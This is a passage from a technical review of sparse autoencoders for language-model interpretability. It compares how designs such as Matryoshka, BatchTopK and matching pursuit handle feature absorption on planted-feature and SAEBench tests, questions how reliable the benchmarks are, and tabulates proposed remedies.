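| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.799 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.773 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

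Here the Matryoshka SAE matched the features worst. The cosine is again an average of closest matches, but it doesn't require one-to-one pairs. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the training of their JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs to suit the dataset, and they did not test ordinary TopK. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on planted trees seems to depend on their training as well as their design.

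### Matching pursuit and overlapping features

Matching pursuit recovered a small planted tree almost perfectly in the experiments of Costa and colleagues, but it matched the planted features poorly here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this to overlap between features, which they changed by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. More overlap reduced explained variance for the other designs but increased it for matching pursuit, even though both measures of its match to the planted features got worse.

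At each step, the search subtracts the best-fitting latent whether or not that latent's feature is present, so it can reduce the error through chance similarities. Among 4,096 random directions in D dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 3.6/√D with it. Subtracting it removes a fraction of the remaining squared error equal to the square of that cosine, or about 13/D, which is about 5 per cent in 256 dimensions but less than 1 per cent in 1,536. A search with more steps than there are features present can therefore improve the reconstruction with latents whose features are absent. A linear encoder is less prone to this because it chooses all its latents at once, without using the error left by the others.

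The search in SynthSAEBench can't stop early, unlike the one in Costa and colleagues' planted experiment, which may make this problem worse. But it takes 25 steps and about 34 features are active, so it usually has real features left to find, and unnecessary steps can't be the whole explanation.

### Absorption across designs in language models

Language models have no known features to match, but the first-letter test targets absorption directly. *SAEBench* applied it to seven designs in a comparison of more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most. Matryoshka SAEs led the other designs by about 30 to 40 per cent on the clearest measures, including absorption. The ranking agrees with the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on planted trees.

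Absorption increased for every design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption also increased with width in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents. A higher L0 reduced absorption, and above an L0 of about 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their overall advantage. We'd expect these trends if tight sparsity budgets reward absorption and nested prefixes counteract that reward.

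The results for absorption and other tests with labelled concepts looked quite different on Pythia-160m. *SAEBench* suggests that such a small model represents concepts like spelling too weakly for these tests to work well.

The scoring rule was also very lenient. The settings listed in *SAEBench* have no minimum share, no minimum cosine with the probe and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, unlike the version that *AbsTopK* describes. If the main latent supplies 90 per cent of the signal and chance overlaps supply the rest, the token still gets an absorption score of 0.1. Rankings within the benchmark are therefore easier to trust than comparisons with scores from other papers.

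More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens. But in BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. An SAE can therefore score well on absorption before it has learned a stable dictionary.

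### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Chanin tested six of the measures in *SAEBench* by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them during training, and comparing three of them with the true quality of SAEs trained on planted features. Two measures failed badly. A perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, which uses correlations such as the one between profession and gender. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents for one category leaves other categories intact, had a correlation close to zero with the average cosine at its standard setting. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as training continued.

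This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since *SAEBench* also counted their results on these two measures in their favour. It may also explain why *Feature Hedging* got conflicting results from two such tests when it varied the weights on the prefixes.

The audit left out the absorption score because the score diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality, so its reliability is still uncertain. Noise probably can't explain differences as large as the one Bussmann and colleagues found between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, since Jin and colleagues' confidence intervals extend about 0.02 either side of the average. A more direct check would be to compute the absorption score on planted trees and compare it with the parent latents' true recall.

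General measures of SAE quality can't replace tests on planted dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. In automated tests of how well a language model could describe the latents, these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. An SAE can evidently do well on such a test without having found the model's features.

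### The remedies compared

The last column of the table combines results from different models, layers and training recipes, so small differences between its rows mean little. Dashes mark gaps in the comparison.

| Remedy | Two-feature calculation | Small planted experiments | Larger benchmarks and language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger TopK budget | No reward for absorption once the budget covers every active feature | A budget that was too large also mixed features | Absorption of at most 2.4% at an L0 of 160 or more on Gemma 2 2B, but imprecise latents |
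| Tied weights | A ReLU SAE can't represent the absorbed code; hedging remains | Recovered four nested features; mixed in the parent when latents were scarce | Absorption, or something like it, persisted on Gemma 2 2B |
| Overlap penalties (OrtSAE, C²R) | Only slight absorption if strengths are similar; weaker protection if the child is much stronger | – | Usually cut absorption by about half or more |
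| Tree-structured penalty | The maximum norm favours the separate code if the child is at least as strong and the tree is right | – | – |
| Matryoshka | Favours a nearly separate code if a prefix divides parent from child; the parent's latent tilts towards the child | Kept parents active; a lone latent mixed in its child | Least absorption in *SAEBench*; best or worst match on SynthSAEBench, depending on the study |
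| Small SAE in each latent | Little absorption between a latent and its own sublatents | – | Less absorption than TopK on Gemma 2 2B; no meaningful hierarchy on images |
| Tree SAE | The layered loss favours the separate code, with some hedging | – | About as little absorption as Matryoshka on GPT-2 small, with better reconstruction |
| Feature forest | Helps only with some arrangements of links | – | Halved absorption in the largest SAE on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.156 to 0.078 |
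| Matching pursuit | One step rewards absorption; with two, both codes are exact if strengths are fixed | Recovered a 20-feature tree when siblings were not too similar | Best reconstruction but poor match on SynthSAEBench; more absorption than TopK on GPT-2 small |
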